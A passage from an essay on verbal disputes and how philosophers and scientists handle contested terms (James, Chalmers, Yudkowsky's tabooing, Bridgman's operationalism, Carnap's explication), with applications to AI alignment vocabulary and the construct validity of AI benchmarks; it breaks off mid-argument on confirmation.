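# Banning, Splitting and Replacing Contested Words: Philosophical Precedents for AI Alignment

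## Disputes about words and the practice of banning a word

A verbal dispute looks like a disagreement about the world but arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means. Someone who suspects that a dispute is verbal can define the contested word, split it in two, replace it with a more exact one, or ban it and see whether any disagreement remains. Philosophers and scientists have developed versions of these remedies since the 1920s, but the standard example of a verbal dispute is older. In *What Pragmatism Means*, William James (1907) described returning from a walk on a camping trip to find the whole party arguing fiercely about a squirrel.

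A group of campers was evenly split over a question about a squirrel, and each side wanted James's vote. The squirrel clings to a tree trunk while a man hurries round the tree to see it, but the squirrel moves just as fast and always keeps the trunk between them. The man goes round the tree, and the squirrel is on the tree, but the campers disagreed about whether he goes round the squirrel. James told them that it depends on what they mean by "going round". If they mean being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, the man goes round it. If they mean being in front of the squirrel, then at its right side, behind it and at its left, he does not, because the squirrel's belly faces him the whole time.

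Most of the campers thought this settled the matter. One or two of the more heated ones called it a "shuffling evasion" and said they had meant plain English "round". It is hard to see what they still wanted to know, since nobody disputed where the man or the squirrel was at any moment.

James drew a general test from the episode. If it would make no practical difference which side was right, the dispute is idle. He took another example from the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald. Chemists had long argued over whether certain compounds contain a hydrogen atom that oscillates inside the molecule or are unstable mixtures of two substances. Ostwald held that the answer could not change the result of any experiment, and compared the dispute to one about whether a brownie or an elf makes dough rise.

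That case is less like the squirrel than James suggests. The chemists had two different pictures of a molecule, and Ostwald's verdict depended on how well he understood what experiments might one day show. A dispute can be idle because its words are confused or because the evidence is out of reach, and clarifying the words helps only with the first problem. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2011) gives an example of the second kind, in which two people disagree about whether the first 10^100 digits of pi contain an odd or an even number of odd digits. Their dispute is pointless even though there is nothing wrong with their words.

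### Words, concepts and kinds of dispute

A word is distinct from the concept that a speaker expresses with it, and both are distinct from the word's extension, the things to which it applies. Suppose two people argue about whether O. J. Simpson, the American football star whom a jury acquitted of killing his ex-wife, was a murderer. They disagree about the extension of "murderer", since only one of them would include Simpson in it. But they may have exactly the same concept of a murderer and disagree about what Simpson did. Chalmers uses the case to show that a difference over extension does not prove a difference over meaning. The Simpson argument is a substantive dispute, one that does not come down to differing uses of a word.

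One also cannot tell from a sentence alone whether a dispute about it is verbal. If two campers agree that the man went round some animal but disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse, a dispute between them over "the man went round the squirrel" is substantive. Whether a dispute is verbal therefore depends on the particular people arguing and what they already agree on.

One way to define a verbal dispute is by the propositions the parties express. A proposition is what someone claims in uttering a sentence. One camper asserts that the man passed through the four compass points around the squirrel. The other denies that he passed by its four sides. Both claims are true, and each camper would accept the other's if he understood it. Chalmers calls this a narrowly verbal dispute because the same sentence expresses different propositions for the two parties, and they agree about the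 truth of both.

The definition misses some cases. Suppose both campers use "go round" however English speakers generally use it, and would accept correction. Suppose too that English speakers use the phrase only in the compass sense. Then one camper asserts and the other denies the same proposition, and the one who denies it is wrong. Yet they disagree about the squirrel only because one of them has a false belief about English. Chalmers therefore counts a dispute over a sentence as broadly verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in the sentence. The broad sense is more useful in practice, since people who are arguing rarely know whether they are expressing one proposition or two.

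A dispute can be verbal even if neither party could define the word. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, insists that the whale is a fish, but he agrees with the biologist Linnaeus that it has lungs and warm blood, unlike other fish. He and Linnaeus need not disagree about whales. They use "fish" for different groups of animals, and probably neither could define his group precisely.

The weak point of the broad definition is the word "because". People may use many words without any beliefs about their meaning, or the campers may disagree about the meaning of "go round" because they disagree about cases like the squirrel, rather than the reverse. Chalmers says he does not know whether this objection is correct. He instead uses a rougher test of whether the parties would agree on the sentence if they agreed on what the word means. They plainly would in the squirrel case and plainly would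 not in the Simpson case.

Many disputes are only partly verbal. Suppose two campers mean different things by "going round" and also disagree about whether the man got all the way round the tree before he gave up. Clarifying what each camper means would resolve part of their dispute, but they would still disagree about how far he walked. Chalmers thinks that verbal disputes affect the literature on almost every philosophical question of the form "What is X?", from free will to art, though always with something substantive mixed in.

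A dispute can be wholly about a word and still matter a lot. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) recall that the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a tomato is a fruit or a vegetable for tax purposes. The Court chose "vegetable" because it held that the law should follow the ordinary meaning of words, not the botanical one. No fact about tomatoes was in doubt, but money depended on the answer. The same is true of contracts and promises, where the meaning of a word can have practical consequences, and whether an act counts as "torture" may change how a whole community treats it. A dispute is merely verbal only if nothing the parties care about depends on how they use the word. The tomato dispute was therefore not merely verbal, unlike the squirrel dispute. Banning the word "vegetable" from the courtroom would have clarified the botany, but the Court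 would still have had to decide how to tax tomatoes.

### Agreement in words only

The same confusion can make people think they agree when they don't. Steffen Koch (2025), in *Merely verbal agreement, speaker-meaning, and defective context*, imagines two prime ministers discussing events in a third country. One approves of the events and says they call for "a strong signal", meaning economic benefits. The other, who disapproves and has sanctions in mind, agrees. In a verbal agreement of this sort, the hearer misunderstands what the speaker asserted, and believes the claim they thought they heard but not the one the speaker made.

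Koch doubts that people misunderstand each other only when they differ over what a word means. Two philosophers may both hold that "free will" normally means the ability to deliberate and to act on the result. One of them, thinking that the conversation is about freedom from the laws of nature, says that people have free will and means that kind of freedom. The other, who does not believe in such freedom, takes the phrase in its normal sense and agrees. Their agreement is only apparent, even though they share a view of what the phrase normally means. Koch concludes that such misunderstandings depend on what the speaker means on the occasion and what the hearer takes the speaker to mean.

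False agreement also tends to last longer than false disagreement. Two researchers might agree to "biweekly" meetings when one means twice a week and the other means every two weeks. If they had seemed to disagree, they would have kept talking and probably found the mistake. Instead, one of them books the rooms, and they discover the misunderstanding when the other doesn't show up. Koch bases this claim on reasoning about how people act on an agreement and doesn't estimate how common such cases are.

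Some experimental evidence suggests that the conditions for verbal disputes are widespread. Marti and colleagues recruited 1,799 people online and gave each of them one animal or one American politician as a target. The participants saw 36 pairs of other animals or politicians and chose which of each pair was more like the target, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Each pair came up twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they were not guessing. But two people picked at random were as likely to disagree as to agree. A statistical model that grouped people with similar answers found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. The participants also guessed how many people in a hundred would answer as they had. For most levels of actual agreement, they guessed about two-thirds, even when hardly anyone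 shared their answer.

It is less clear how much this bears on disputes, because two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still identify the same birds as finches. The overconfidence is more relevant, because people who assume that most others think as they do have little reason to ask what anyone means.

### Yudkowsky's taboo

The practice of banning a word, which alignment researchers later borrowed, is named after a party game. In Hasbro's Taboo, a player has to make a partner guess the word on a card without saying that word or five others printed below it. For "baseball", the other banned words are "sport", "bat", "hit", "pitch" and "base". A good player says that it is what the Yankees play. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Taboo Your Words*, thought instead of an artificial conflict between groups, in which people hit a thrown spheroid with a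 wooden cylinder and run between safe positions. His clue is slower, but it would tell someone who didn't know baseball something about the game.

To taboo a word, in the sense that Yudkowsky gave the term, is to forbid it and its synonyms in a discussion, so that speakers have to describe what they mean. As a procedure it goes roughly like this:

1. Forbid the contested word and its short synonyms. For "free will", Yudkowsky would also bar "choose", "act", "decide", "determined" and "responsible".
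2. Do not coin a new word or phrase to do the old one's work.
3. Describe what an observer would see, and the mechanism that produces it.
4. If part of the new description comes into dispute, forbid that too and go again.

Yudkowsky presents the ban as a more demanding alternative to the usual philosophical advice to define one's terms. He rules out new labels because, as he argues in *Replace the Symbol with the Substance* (2008), a familiar word lets people skip the details of the thing it names, and a new word would soon do the same. He also applies the ban to private thought. A student who may not use the words "education" or "degree" has to describe sitting in a room, hearing material and forgetting it after the test, and may then notice that no learning is going on.

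His worked example is the old puzzle about whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is in the forest to hear it. He says in *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* that he once saw people start this argument in earnest. *Disputing Definitions* gives the argument to two invented characters, Albert and Barry. Albert says there is a sound, since the falling trunk sends vibrations through the air. Barry answers that no one hears anything. Albert points out that a computer can store a "sound file" with nobody listening, and they turn to a dictionary, which lists both pressure waves and the sensation of hearing. They never disagree about what happens in the forest, and by the end they are arguing about English without having noticed.

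If Albert and Barry can't use the word "sound", Albert says that the tree produces acoustic vibrations, Barry says that it produces no auditory experiences, and each can accept what the other has said. If they disagreed about "acoustic vibrations", they could speak of pressure waves in a material, and if they disagreed about "wave", they could write down the wave equation.

Yudkowsky also suggests that Albert and Barry might each coin a word, "alberzle" for the vibrations and "bargulum" for the experience. Two words keep the two meanings apart, whereas a single replacement for "sound" would be just as ambiguous, so coining them can help even though it seems to break the rule against new labels. It is enough to stop a quarrel, but it helps less when someone wants to look afresh at the thing being described.

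In another exchange in *Taboo Your Words*, Albert and Barry argue about whether Socrates is "human". When they stop using the word, they still disagree, because Albert expects Socrates to die after drinking hemlock and Barry expects him to live. This is a residual dispute, a disagreement that the speakers can still state without the contested word, and they could settle it by watching what happens when Socrates drinks the hemlock.

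Banning a word can also reveal a disagreement that the word was hiding. Yudkowsky imagines asking a group of futurists whether the world will have "Artificial Intelligence" within thirty years. He guesses that at least half would say yes and congratulate one another on their consensus. If they then had to describe what they expect to see without using the term, or words like "computers" and "think", their predictions might differ considerably. The ban would then start a dispute, and the futurists would be better off for having it.

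The futurists are hypothetical, and Yudkowsky claims only that his remedy for Albert and Barry would end "a substantial fraction" of disputes over categories, without counting any. The descriptions that replace a word can also be incomplete. A reader of *Replace the Symbol with the Substance* pointed out that people often play baseball with aluminum bats, which the description of a bat as a wooden cylinder leaves out. Anyone who spells out a familiar word is likely to omit something the word covered, and two people who then agree on the incomplete description may have changed the topic without meaning to.

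Researchers in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what their developers intend, took up the practice of banning words because they distrusted their own vocabulary. In *2018 Update*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also worked, Nate Soares (2018) admitted that he had to take care to avoid nonsense when explaining "optimization" or "aiming", and argued that nobody could safely direct a very powerful system with concepts that unclear. *Tabooing 'Agent' for Prosaic Alignment* restates the alignment problem without relying on agency, goals or optimization, but concludes that treating them as fundamental is probably justified. Chalmers made banning a word a test of whether a dispute is verbal. All these uses depend on knowing when removing a word ends a dispute and when it only takes away the means of stating one, which is harder than the example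 of the falling tree suggests.

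## Defining a term by how it is measured

Yudkowsky asks people who have given up a word to describe what an observer would see. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Percy Bridgman (1927) had asked his fellow physicists for something stricter, an operational definition of each term, which defines the term by the procedure used to measure or test for it. He wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". This view became known as operationalism, or operationism among psychologists.

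Bridgman had a practical reason to think this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he created pressures in his Harvard laboratory nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before. The existing gauges broke down before he reached those pressures, so he had to keep inventing new ones. He could hardly avoid wondering what "pressure" meant where no gauge worked.

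The larger prompt was Einstein's special theory of relativity. Earlier physicists assumed that two events either happened at the same time or did not, regardless of who observed them. Newton had declined to define time because everyone knew what it was. Einstein asked how anyone would find out whether two events are simultaneous. An observer can see whether events that happen side by side coincide, but needs a further procedure for events that happen far apart. Einstein's procedure was to send light from each event to the point halfway between them and call the events simultaneous if both signals arrive together. When observers in relative motion follow this procedure, two events may be simultaneous for one observer and not for another.

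Bridgman thought physicists could have been ready for this without new experiments. If they had asked how to judge whether distant events are simultaneous, they would have noticed that the procedure involves an observer, and would have allowed that the answer might depend on how the observer moves. He thought physics could be excused for needing such a revolution once, but that it would be a disgrace to need another.

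### Length by rod and by light

Bridgman's main example is length, which looks like the simplest concept in physics. To measure a house lot, one lays a rod along it, marks where the rod ends, moves the rod up to the mark and counts how many times it fits. Even this takes some care, since the rod must be at its standard temperature and must not be a magnet.

A moving street car is harder to measure. One could climb aboard with the rod and measure it as before, but that fails for anything too fast to board, so Einstein used another procedure. Observers with synchronised clocks stand all along the ground. The two who are level with the front and back of the car at an agreed instant mark their positions, and someone then measures the distance between the marks with the rod. Both procedures give the same length for a car at rest. As the car speeds up, the length measured on board stays the same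 but the length measured from the ground shrinks, though far too little to notice in a street car. Two physicists who argued about whether motion shortens the car could therefore be having a verbal dispute, in which each is right about a different length.

Length can also be measured with light. A surveyor measures a base line with a tape, sights a distant point from each end, and calculates the distance from the angles. This assumes that light travels in straight lines and that Euclid's geometry holds for large triangles. Bridgman called length measured with a rod "tactual" and length measured with light "optical", and said that strictly they are two concepts and should have two names. Physicists used one name because they had never detected a difference between the results. He accepted that as a practical excuse, but a more accurate experiment might one day reveal a difference.

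At greater distances, nobody can use a rod. Astronomers infer how far away the remotest stars are from evidence such as their brightness and spectrum, and Bridgman concluded that a star's distance of 100,000 light years is a different kind of thing from a goal post's distance of 100 metres. The problem is worse for very small lengths. Physicists of the time calculated the diameter of an electron, about 10^-13 cm, by solving equations from the theory of electricity. To check whether those equations hold at that scale, they would have had to measure lengths that small, and every method they had for doing so relied on the equations.

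### Questions that no procedure could answer

The rule is useful for identifying empty questions. The mathematician William Clifford had asked whether everything might change size together as the solar system moves through space. Any measuring rod would change too, so nobody could detect the difference. James had only called such disputes idle, but Bridgman concluded that the question has no meaning. He suspected that many questions about society and philosophy would fail the same test. He also warned that anyone who applied it in conversation would become universally unpopular.

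Clifford's question fails because of what measuring with a rod is, no matter who does it or when. The rule is less convincing where a procedure just doesn't exist yet. Bridgman held that concepts are meaningless in regions that experiment has not reached, and he thought that landing people on the moon would always remain a dream. On a strict reading, asking for the length of a boulder on the moon, as measured by rod, was meaningless in 1927 and became meaningful in 1969, when an astronaut could walk up to one. It seems better to say that the question always had a meaning but nobody could answer it before then.

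Under this rule, every measuring procedure defines a new concept. Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, a history of operationism in psychology, reports an objection that L. J. Russell made in 1928. If length by ruler and length by triangulation are different concepts, their agreement means no more than a thermometer in someone's mouth and a ruler across their chest both reading 37. Nor would there be any reason to worry if the results differed wildly. There is also no obvious place to stop dividing concepts, since using two rulers, or one ruler on two different days, also counts as two procedures.

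Bridgman's partial answer was that physicists should start by assuming that two procedures measure two things. If the results agree wherever both procedures work, physicists can then consider whether the two things are one. This is sensible advice, but it depends on two procedures being able to measure the same thing, which his definition does not allow.

People can mean more by a word than any procedure they have for applying it. The eighteenth-century potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to know how hot his kilns were, but they were hot enough to boil the mercury in a thermometer and melt its glass. He noticed that clay shrinks in great heat and based a scale on the shrinkage, starting at red heat. This was a new procedure with its own numbers and no connection to any thermometer, much as Bridgman would have wished. But people kept asking what his numbers were in ordinary degrees, so Wedgwood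 converted them using the expansion of silver, and got 21,877°F for his air furnace.

The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that Wedgwood's figures could not be right. They put silver's melting point at four and a half times red heat, yet anyone who had worked with silver crucibles knew that they melt soon after they glow bright red. Daniell was relying on rough knowledge of how fuel and fire heat things. If "temperature" above red heat had meant only the shrinkage of Wedgwood's clay, his objection would have made no sense.

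### Carnap's reduction sentences

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap was one of the logical positivists, who tied the meaning of a statement to the experiences that would confirm it. In 1928, Carnap held that scientists could define all their concepts in terms of experience, as Lutz recounts in *Two Constants in Carnap's View on Scientific Theories*. By the time he wrote *Testability and Meaning* (1936–37), Carnap had decided that this was impossible even for a plain word like "soluble".

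The obvious definition of "soluble", that a thing dissolves whenever someone puts it in water, wrongly includes everything that is never put in water. Carnap's example was a wooden match that had never been put in water and that he had burnt up the day before. In the logic he was using, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, so it is true of the match that whenever someone puts it in water, it dissolves. The definition therefore counts the match as soluble.

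Carnap's solution was to move the test to the front. He called the result a reduction sentence: if someone puts x in water, then x is soluble if and only if it dissolves. With W for "is in water", D for "dissolves" and S for "soluble", the two versions are:

- Definition: S(x) ↔ for every time t, [W(x, t) → D(x, t)]
- Reduction sentence: for every time t, W(x, t) → [S(x) ↔ D(x, t)]

The definition makes being put in water part of what "soluble" means, whereas the reduction sentence applies only to things that are put in water. A sugar lump that dissolves in water is soluble, and a pebble that doesn't is not. The burnt match was never put in water, so the rule doesn't determine whether it was soluble. The word is undefined for anything that nobody has tested, and Carnap called these cases the term's "region of indeterminateness".

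One could fill the gap by declaring all untested things soluble, or all of them insoluble. Carnap thought that no scientist would want to do either, because they would have to revoke the declaration as soon as they learned more. They would rather add laws as they discover them. One such law is that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble. Since other pieces of wood have failed to dissolve, this law implies that the match was insoluble. "Soluble" then remains undefined only for substances that nobody has ever put in water, and further laws may settle some of those cases too.

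Someone who has a definition of a word can always use the longer phrase instead. Carnap pointed out that a term introduced by reduction sentences generally can't be eliminated in this way, which is awkward for anyone who wants to ban words. A chemist who may not say "soluble" can report what dissolved and what did not, but that leaves out sugar that has never been put in water. Saying that this sugar "would dissolve" in water only rephrases "soluble", and Yudkowsky's ban covers synonyms.

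Reduction sentences also give a better account of agreement between procedures. A physicist can measure an electric current by the heat it produces in a wire, by how far it deflects a magnetic needle, or by how much silver it separates out of a solution. Carnap would write one reduction sentence for each method. Each sentence alone is a convention about how to use the word "current". Together, they imply that whenever the needle moves a certain distance, a certain amount of silver comes out of the solution each minute. That claim doesn't mention current, and an experiment could show it to be false. Anyone who uses one word for several procedures is therefore predicting that their results will agree. Russell's thermometer and ruler involve no such prediction, since nobody expects people's temperatures to vary with their chest measurements.

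### Hempel's objection and Bridgman's retreat

Carl Hempel, another philosopher close to the positivists, argued in 1966 that Bridgman's caution would defeat one of the main purposes of science, which is to give a simple and unified account of what scientists observe. Hempel pictured scientific concepts as knots in a net whose threads are laws. Temperature is useful because so many laws involve it. Hempel called this quality "systematic import", according to the lecture notes *Operationism*. If each kind of thermometer had its own concept of temperature, each concept would need its own set of laws, and Hempel thought there would be no end to such concepts.

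He also pointed out that scientists use their theories to correct their procedures. For example, physicists adjust the reading of Bridgman's own rod when it is warm because they know a law about how materials expand. Bridgman could make the adjustment part of the procedure, but the reason for making it would still come from the law. If the procedure alone fixed what "length" means, there would have been nothing to correct.

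Bridgman and Hempel disagreed about more than definitions, since Bridgman doubted that nature allows an account as simple as Hempel hoped for. The street car example gives Bridgman some support, because physicists who assumed a single concept of length had been wrong about fast-moving bodies. But relativity also provides exact formulas connecting the two lengths, the sort of law Hempel wanted scientists to look for. When Bridgman complained that Einstein had forgotten his own lesson in the general theory of relativity, Einstein replied that not every assertion of a physical theory needs to be separately testable.

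By then Bridgman had given up much of the original claim. In 1938, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". He now said that to know what someone means by a term is to know the conditions under which they would use it. He also counted calculation and other "paper-and-pencil" work as operations. The physicist Henry Margenau objected that the doctrine is trivial if work on paper counts, since almost any concept then passes, and that it excludes too much of physics if only laboratory work counts. In 1953 Bridgman told a symposium on operationalism that he felt he had "created a Frankenstein". He still recommended the habit of asking what people do when they apply a concept, which doesn't require believing that the concept is nothing more than what they do.

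### From intelligence tests to AI benchmarks

Psychologists adopted the doctrine more enthusiastically than physicists did. The Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring had anticipated part of it in 1923, four years before Bridgman's book, when he wrote in a magazine article that "intelligence is what the tests test". This definition ends any argument about what intelligence really is, but it also means that no intelligence test can be bad. If two tests rank the same children differently, each perfectly measures its own kind of intelligence, and a school has no basis for choosing between them.

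A single procedure can also measure several things at once. In the 1930s Edward Tolman proposed to define a rat's demand for food by keeping it hungry for a set number of hours and counting how often it would cross an electrified grid to eat. Green objects that the count depends on the rat's tolerance for shocks as well as its hunger. He adds that someone who wanted a purely operational definition could have defined demand by the hours without food alone. Tolman had reason to relate the two measures only if he thought both had something to do with a state inside the rat.

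In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote the standard account of how to study such states, which nobody can observe directly. They called what a test is meant to measure a construct, and a test has construct validity if its results reflect the construct. Asking whether a test has construct validity makes sense only if the construct is something more than the test. Four years later Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed investigating this by measuring several traits by several methods and comparing the results. Suppose a psychologist measures anxiety and sociability, each by questionnaire and by interview. The two anxiety scores should agree with each other (convergent validity), and more closely than the anxiety questionnaire agrees with the sociability questionnaire (discriminant validity). If the two questionnaires agree more closely than the two anxiety scores do,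 the questionnaire scores may depend mostly on how people fill in questionnaires.

AI researchers now have the same problem with benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Names like "reasoning" and "safety" suggest something much broader than what the benchmarks test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. About 78% defined what they set out to measure, though the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions contested. Only 53% of all the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to.

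Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied Campbell and Fiske's approach to 56 benchmarks. They ran 53 models on the benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured. The groups covered four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety concepts, such as bias and refusal. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose rankings seemed to depend on how models formatted their answers. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated how closely the two benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed.

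Many of the safety benchmarks that shared a label did not agree. Bias benchmarks often had near-zero or negative correlations with one another, as did refusal benchmarks and benchmarks for detecting unsafe content. The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, since a reasoning benchmark often agreed with a knowledge benchmark as closely as with another reasoning benchmark.

The scoring method mattered a great deal, which was Campbell and Fiske's concern. Desai and colleagues tested whether a shared concept or a shared answer format better predicted agreement between any two of the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Format was about twice as strong a predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138. When they reduced format to two categories, benchmarks judged by a language model and all others, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted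 agreement.

BBQ seems to be mislabelled as a test of social bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with their rankings on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

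Two bias benchmarks may correlate weakly because one of them is bad or because "bias" covers several largely unrelated things. Even a strong correlation may not show that two benchmarks measure the same thing, since larger models tend to do better at almost everything, just as children's height and vocabulary both rise with age. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the abilities researchers extract from benchmark scores by standard statistical methods are often a proxy for model size. Desai and colleagues did not correct for general ability, so reasoning and knowledge may be more distinct than their results suggest. Rival measures of goal-directedness in AI systems will need the same kind of comparison.

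In one case the comparison supported splitting a term. A model that declines every request gets a perfect score for refusing harmful ones, so researchers built separate benchmarks for "over-refusal", the tendency to decline harmless requests. Desai and colleagues found that models which did better on refusal tended to do worse on over-refusal, and that a single underlying trait predicted the two sets of answers poorly. Testing the same models both ways gave a reason to keep the two names. Splitting a term by procedure is safe only while people keep making such comparisons. If surveyors and builders had each defined "length" by their own method and never compared results, nobody would have had a reason to use a surveyor's figures to order fencing.

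## Carnap's explication: replacing a vague concept with an exact one

An exact definition can be useless. In *Logical Foundations of Probability*, Carnap (1950) remarked that psychologists had sometimes defined a new quantity by a precise set of tests, then dropped it because they found no law connecting it to anything else. He wanted a way of choosing new concepts that took account of what people would do with them, and he called it explication.

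Carnap's explication replaces an inexact concept, the explicandum, with a more exact one, the explicatum, for a stated purpose. The explicandum may come from everyday speech or from an earlier stage of a science. Yudkowsky removes a word and has people use the words they have left, whereas Carnap gives them a better one. Carnap also required less than Bridgman, because an explicatum's rules of use must be explicit but don't have to describe a measurement. They can also fall short of a full definition, as his reduction sentences for "soluble" did.

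### Clarifying the question

Carnap complained that philosophers tend to skip the first step and start answering questions like "What is causality?" or "What is life?" before they have checked that everyone understands the question in the same way. Nobody can define the explicandum exactly at this stage, or there would be no need to replace it. But people can give examples of the uses they have in mind and the uses they want to leave out, and add an informal explanation. Carnap thought they had said enough once a listener could predict how they would apply the word in most simple cases.

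Someone who asks about salt might say that they mean what people keep in the kitchen, not the many compounds that chemists call salts. This clarifies the question but doesn't yet supply the explicatum, which might be "sodium chloride". Similarly, someone who asks what "true" means might say that they mean the word as applied to statements, not as in "true friend" or "true democracy". The logician Alfred Tarski had already produced an exact definition of truth in this sense for the statements of formal languages.

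Clarifying a word can settle a verbal dispute before anyone proposes an explicatum. James told the campers that "going round" could mean two things and described both in plain words. The campers needed nothing more exact, though a geometer might have. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, points out that clarification starts from a word, which may have several meanings, and ends with a single concept.

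### The four criteria

Carnap judged a proposed explicatum by four criteria:

1. Similarity: people can use the explicatum in most of the cases in which they have used the explicandum.
2. Exactness: the explicatum has explicit rules of use, which connect it to a system of other scientific concepts.
3. Fruitfulness: people can use the explicatum to state many general truths, which are empirical laws for a concept like temperature and theorems for a concept of logic.
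4. Simplicity: the definition of the explicatum, and the laws that involve it, are as simple as the other criteria allow.

Each of these requirements is a matter of degree. Simplicity is the least important, and normally matters only when candidate explicata meet the others about equally well.

Carnap illustrates a trade-off between the criteria with the word "fish". In everyday speech, a fish was roughly any animal that lives in water. Ishmael followed this old usage in *Moby-Dick* when he insisted that the whale is a fish, and people once called the whale and the sturgeon the royal fish, according to The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?*. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, which Carnap labelled "Piscis" to distinguish the two. It covers cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and breathe through gills, so it excludes whales and seals.

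Carnap held that people who called whales fish were applying their own word correctly, so the zoologists had not refuted them. The zoologists' discoveries about animals gave them a reason to change the rules for using the word, but the change itself was a decision. They could have defined an equally exact concept that included whales and seals and was much closer to ordinary usage, but they had little to gain from it, since animals that live in water have few other features in common. Zoologists can make far more true generalizations about Piscis. They therefore chose fruitfulness over similarity to the everyday concept, though only for zoology, since the everyday concept, as Brun notes, suits a fishmonger well.

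Astronomers made a similar decision about Pluto. They kept finding objects that resembled the nine known planets, and they had no agreed definition for deciding which to count as planets. In 2006, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, is massive enough for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Eight of the nine planets met the definition. Pluto did not, and it was reclassified without astronomers learning anything new about it.

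### Warmth and temperature

People can describe heat with three kinds of concept. They can sort things into warm and cold, say that one thing is warmer than another, or give each thing a temperature. Carnap called these classificatory, comparative and quantitative concepts. He thought that languages often acquire them in that order, and that each lets people state more informative laws than the one before.

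Carnap treated temperature as an explicatum for "warmer", in the sense of feeling warmer. Similarity requires only that the thing that feels warmer has the higher temperature in most cases. Suppose someone enters a moderately heated room twice, first from an overheated room and later from the cold outside. The room feels warmer the second time, but the thermometer gives the same reading or a slightly lower one. People then say they thought the room was warmer but were mistaken, rather than concluding that something is wrong with the concept of temperature. Carnap took this as a sign that "warmer" has changed its meaning. It used to describe a comparison of sensations, and by that standard the visitor made no mistake.

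Two things can also feel equally warm but differ in temperature. One could define temperature so that this never happened, which would bring it closer to the explicandum. Carnap objected that this would make both the definition and the laws much more complicated. It is also doubtful whether such a definition would work. If each basin in a long row held water very slightly warmer than the water in the one before, no neighbouring pair would feel different. Under the definition, every basin would have the same temperature as the next, so the first would have the same temperature as the last, although one feels cold and the other hot.

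Carnap also imagined people who could see whether mercury expands but could not measure how much. They would have an exact concept of "warmer" but no concept of temperature. If they could measure the expansion but found no important laws involving the result, they would have no reason to keep the concept of temperature. Temperature is worth keeping because it appears in many laws, a quality Hempel called systematic import. Wedgwood's clay scale also did badly on similarity, which was in effect Daniell's complaint.

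Carnap's criteria are rather inexact. He never fully explained exactness, though he liked the philosopher Arne Naess's proposal that one expression is more precise than another if every reasonable interpretation of the first is also a reasonable interpretation of the second, but not the reverse. Fruitfulness is harder to define. Counting laws doesn't measure it because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, anyone can turn one law into endlessly many by making trivial changes to it. For example, if metals expand when heated, then they expand when heated on a Tuesday, and also when heated on a Wednesday. Scientists therefore have to judge which laws are worth having.

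Carnap also didn't say how to weigh the criteria against each other. In *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015) argue that similarity and fruitfulness are in tension, and that exactness should matter only so far as it makes a concept more fruitful. An explicatum that matches the old concept very closely is unlikely to reveal much, while one that departs far from it is open to Peter Strawson's objection that Carnap has changed the subject. Zoologists could accept a large departure from the everyday concept of fish because they wanted a concept for zoology and weren't trying to capture what the ordinary word meant.

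### What it means to confirm a hypothesis

Carnap developed the method mainly for the vocabulary of evidence. Scientists often say that an experiment confirms a theory, and they understand one another well enough. The trouble starts when someone tries to state general rules for the word, as Hempel (1945) did in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*. He considered several conditions that a definition of confirmation might have to satisfy. Three of them matter here, and each looks reasonable by itself:

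- Entailment condition: evidence confirms whatever follows from it. The report that something is black confirms that it is black or grey.
- Consequence condition: evidence that confirms a hypothesis also confirms whatever follows from that hypothesis.
- Converse consequence condition: evidence that confirms a hypothesis also confirms any stronger hypothesis from which it follows. Experiments that confirm Galileo's law of falling bodies seem to confirm Newton's law of gravitation too, and Galileo's law follows from Newton's with some further assumptions.

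Hempel showed that anyone who accepts all three must accept that any evidence confirms any hypothesis. Let E be the report that a certain object is a raven, and let H be Hooke's law, which relates the stretching of a spring to the force on it. The argument then takes three steps:

1. E follows from E, so E confirms E.
2. E follows from "E and H", so E confirms "E and H".
3. H follows from "E and H", so E confirms H.

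Seeing a raven therefore confirms a law about springs. The argument doesn't depend on anything specific to ravens or springs, so it works for any evidence and any hypothesis.

Hempel gave up the converse consequence condition, which allows the second step. He thought the case of Galileo and Newton had misled people because the two laws have a special connection. Newton's law covers any two bodies, and Galileo's covers the case where one is the Earth and the other is near its surface. Hooke's law has no such connection with a raven. Giving up the condition blocks the argument, but the second step still seems more natural than a simple mistake should.

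Carnap's explanation was that "confirms" has two senses. Write P(H) for the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in, and P(H|E) for its probability given the evidence. Someone who says that E confirms H may mean either of these:

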